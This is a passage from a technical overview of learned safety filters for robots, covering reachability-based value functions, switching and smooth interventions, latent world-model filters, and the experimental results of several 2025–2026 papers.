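If the task controller never brakes, the switching filter lets the car coast to 11 m, where one more step would bring the value to zero, and then brakes fully. The smooth filter starts braking gently about 20 m from the wall, because coasting lowers the value by 1 m per step and the rule lets it fall by at most one tenth. It therefore interferes with the task while the car is still far from danger. A lower α delays this interference. At α = 0 the rule only protects the boundary, although it still chooses the smallest sufficient correction instead of the strongest one.

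### Missed and needless interventions

If the network's value is 2 m too high everywhere, the switching filter lets the car coast to 9 m from the wall, and the car then hits the wall at about 3 m/s even under full braking. If the value is 2 m too low, the filter brakes at 13 m and never lets the car come within 2 m of the wall, so the car can't do a task that requires parking closer. Setting ε to 2 m corrects the first error but makes the filter too cautious wherever the network was accurate.

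The switching rule depends only on whether the value is above the threshold. The smooth rule also depends on how the value changes from one state to the next. If the network gets those changes wrong, the smooth rule can intervene too early or too late, even if the learned boundary is perfect.

### A racing car at 10 m/s

Feng and colleagues tested a smooth filter on simulated F1Tenth cars in September 2026, using the hybrid training method described earlier. The network has 16,390 inputs: a 128 × 128 black-and-white map of the track around the car, five other numbers such as speed and steering angle, and the time. The map covers a larger area at higher speeds so that it extends far enough ahead of the car. Training on 20 tracks took about an hour, with an adversary that pushed the car sideways and weakened its controls.

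Because the method avoids gradients, the filter samples a batch of candidate controls. It subtracts a safety allowance, taken from a statistical test, from the current value and from each candidate's predicted next value. It keeps the candidates whose reduced next value is at least (1 − Δt) times the reduced current value, where Δt is the time step in seconds. The filter then applies the remaining candidate closest to the task action, or switches to the learned safe policy if none remains.

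The task controller was a deliberately poor sampling planner. Over 50 trials of 40 seconds each, the filtered car had no collisions on training or unseen tracks, and it still averaged more than 9 m/s. Without the filter, the collision rate was 56% on training tracks and 48% on unseen ones. With only 50 trials, the 95% confidence bound on the filtered car's collision rate is about 6%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

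The problem is easier than the number of inputs suggests, because the simulated car has only seven state variables and the image is drawn from a known map rather than taken by a camera. The test shows that a safety value can be computed from an image and carry over to new tracks, which would not be possible with a network that relies on one track's coordinates.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on smaller tracks and put the filter on a physical radio-controlled car. The car completed 10 laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at an average of 1.07 m/s. The unfiltered controller, which followed the racing line at full speed, collided three times in its first lap. The test relied on a slow warm-up lap to build the map, motion-capture cameras to locate the car, and a laptop to do all the computing. The onboard laser scanner had lost track of the car's position at higher speeds.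 The filter worked with about 50 milliseconds of delay, and even though the real car took different commands from the simulated one.

### When there is a simulator but no equations

Training on the HJ equation requires the Hamiltonian H, the fastest rate at which any control can raise V. With only a simulator to work from, Chilakamarri and colleagues estimate H by trial before they train the value function:

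1. The program draws a random state x and a random direction p, which stands in for the still unknown gradient ∇V.
2. It simulates one short step under each of many random controls, and divides each change of state by the length of the step to get a velocity.
3. It records the largest value of p · velocity, together with the control that produced it.
4. One network learns to predict this maximum from x and p, and another learns to predict the control.

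Directions of length 1 are enough, because doubling the gradient doubles H. DeepReach can then train as usual, with the first network computing H. The gradients that arise during this training will not be uniformly random, so the program then collects more samples near those gradients and repeats both stages of training. For a five-variable bicycle robot, collecting 500,000 samples with 10,000 controls each took about five minutes, and training the network took 20 minutes.

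When the dynamics are not affine in the control, trying only the control limits can underestimate H but, apart from simulation error, cannot overestimate it. The exact solution with this H is therefore conservative, which fits the earlier results for the sliding car.

### Filters inside a learned world model

No practical simulator exists for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, and nobody can write down the state of the bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both the state and the dynamics with a world model trained on recordings of the robot. An encoder turns camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from z and an action.

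The failure margin comes from labelled images. A person marks the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table, and a classifier l(z) learns to give at least +δ for safe images and at most −δ for failures. Its loss for each image is

max{ 0, δ − l(z) } if the image is safe, and max{ 0, δ + l(z) } if it shows a failure.

RL then trains a critic and a safe policy with Fisac's discounted equation, using transitions predicted by the world model, so any spills during this training are simulated. To keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data, each simulated episode starts from a real recorded image, and episodes in the first test lasted only 25 steps.

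That first test used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solution exists. The filter that used only images and the car's heading wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe, compared with 1.1% for an RL filter that used the true state and margin. It was also more cautious, wrongly classifying 2.1% of states as unsafe, compared with 0.8% for the other filter. Its safe policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 safe starting states, compared with 246 for the other filter's policy.

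In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recording, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starts, the filter cut the failure rate from 36% to 20% and raised success from 64% to 80%. A filter based on expected cost, with a strict threshold, still failed in 22% of runs and left 70% unfinished.

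For the real bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations of spilling. They trained a bad task policy by having people lift a sealed bag from the wrong end. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4, and in 3 of those a single sweet fell out. A good policy performed the same with and without the filter.

### Smooth overrides need a smooth margin

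A switching filter can prevent a spill by stopping the robot from lifting the bag at all. The smooth rule would suit such tasks better, but it works badly with a classifier as the margin. If the classifier outputs +1 for every image of the braking car before it touches the wall and −1 afterward, then V is +1 at 12 m and still +1 after a step of coasting. Because V has not fallen, the smooth rule brakes no earlier than the switching rule.

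Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, prove that the steepest slope of the discounted safety value is at most

L · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ·F) }

Here L is the steepest slope of the margin, F is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states, and γ·F must be below 1. This shows that a margin with a gradual slope is enough to give the value a gradual slope, though the value can still have one when the margin is steep. A steep margin did cause problems in a grid solution for a simple car, where using a classifier as the margin made all the sampled actions look about equally safe.

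Their remedy is to penalize steep slopes while training the classifier on the same yes-or-no labels. They also train the critic on actions from both the safe policy and the task policy, because a smooth filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions, and a critic trained only on the safe policy's actions is unreliable for them. On a real arm lifting a bag, the rate of safe task completion was 80% with the smooth filter, compared with 38% with switching.

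### One filter for several robots

A gripper movement that is safe for one robot can drive another robot's elbow into an obstacle. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter for five kinds of two-armed robot. A pretrained vision network describes the scene, and the program represents the robot as a sequence of links, each with its position, its velocity, and its distance and direction to parts of the scene. The critic scores every link and takes a smoothed minimum, so the link in most danger largely determines the overall score. The safe policy outputs one movement per joint. Because all links share the same network weights, the filter works on arms with six or seven joints.

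RL trains the filter in a simulator, with no world model. The margin is the simulated distance between spheres around the robot and a box around the obstacle. In each test, the researchers trained on four robots and held out the fifth.

| | No filter | Robots used in training | Held-out robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Completed tasks | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |

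Some transfer clearly occurs, since a filter trained only on six-jointed arms reduced the seven-jointed Franka arm's collision rate from 66.0% to 60.4%. But the Piper robot's collision rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0% when it was left out of training. Training on four robots instead of one lowered the collision rate on held-out robots by less than five percentage points, which is smaller than the variation between individual models.

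The discount may explain part of the high collision rate. At γ = 0.9 and 25 steps per second, an event one second away is weighted at only 7%, and this kind of discounting makes even the exact value too optimistic. The filter also switches at a value of exactly zero, with no margin for error. The researchers acknowledge that collision rates remain high and that the filter has no formal guarantee. They propose statistical calibration and hardware tests as next steps. Speed would also be a problem on hardware, because one evaluation took 73 milliseconds on their graphics card and a control step lasts only 40 milliseconds.

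### Constraints stated in words

All these filters have a fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change it at run time with an example image. The failure set then consists of the latent states whose similarity to the example exceeds a calibrated threshold.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, specify the safety constraint in a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The encoder of π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions, converts this sentence, two camera views and the robot's joint readings into 2,048 numbers. The critic and the safe policy both use these numbers as input, so the same scene can have a different safety value when the sentence changes.

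The table compares this filter with separate filters for each constraint, over 50 simulated scenes per task.

| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | One language filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Placing a block: success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
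| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |

The filter responds to the sentence naming the obstacle. In a separate block-placing test, the arm touched the object named as an obstacle in 26% of runs, and an unnamed one in 74% when the task controller steered toward it. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, contact with the named obstacle rose to 52%. The wiping results are poor, since the filter prevented few collisions and stopped the arm from doing almost all of the wiping.

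Here too the margin comes from distances in the simulator, although the filter takes only images as input. The researchers had hoped to get the margin from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They tested eleven of these models on 250 images that showed failures and 250 that didn't. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, identified only 56.4% of the failures. Another model identified 85.6% but also labeled most of the harmless images as failures. The filter is limited to the types of constraint it was trained on, such as avoiding or approaching an object, and the researchers state that it doesn't guarantee that any of them will be met.

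### What "safe" means when everything is learned

A positive value in a latent filter means the critic estimates that some policy can avoid every predicted latent state that the classifier labels a failure. Nakamura and colleagues say that even an exact solution would guarantee only that the robot will "try its hardest to avoid failure in its representation of the world". They claim no formal guarantee for the trained filter, because the world model, the classifier and the critic can each be wrong.

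The world model can only predict outcomes like those in its data, so the recordings must include some failures. The sweets filter still worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In one of these cases it intervened before the spill but could not stop it. Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When the researchers trained a world model only on data from a car driving straight or turning left, the filter rejected every state in which the car needed to turn right.

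A positive value is an even weaker sign of safety when the world model's predictions are random, because the latent Bellman equation averages the values of the possible next states. For example, an action with a 90% chance of a value of +1 and a 10% chance of −1 scores +0.8, so the filter allows it. The paper mentions taking the worst of several samples as a more cautious option.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that optimistic predictions in unfamiliar situations can make a filter miss even failures it has trained on. Its method, UNISafe, counts a latent state as a failure when several prediction networks disagree about it. But networks trained on the same data can all make similar wrong predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) drove a simulated car into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast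 as in training. The disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius, which grows after an unexpectedly large error and can shrink after small ones. It then searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state and applies the switching rule to that value. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered away in time.

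They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that uses a dustpan to tip a tomato into a bin. When the filters received images that were ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier method. In a simulated task with similar faults, UNISafe had fewer failures than their filter, but it often stopped the robot.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on the fraction of steps in which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings of the tomato experiment, this fraction is at most 0.45 + 17/T for a run of T steps, with a probability of at least 75%. The bound does not directly limit how often the robot fails. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees, because it can only become more cautious after a camera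 image shows that the world model was wrong.
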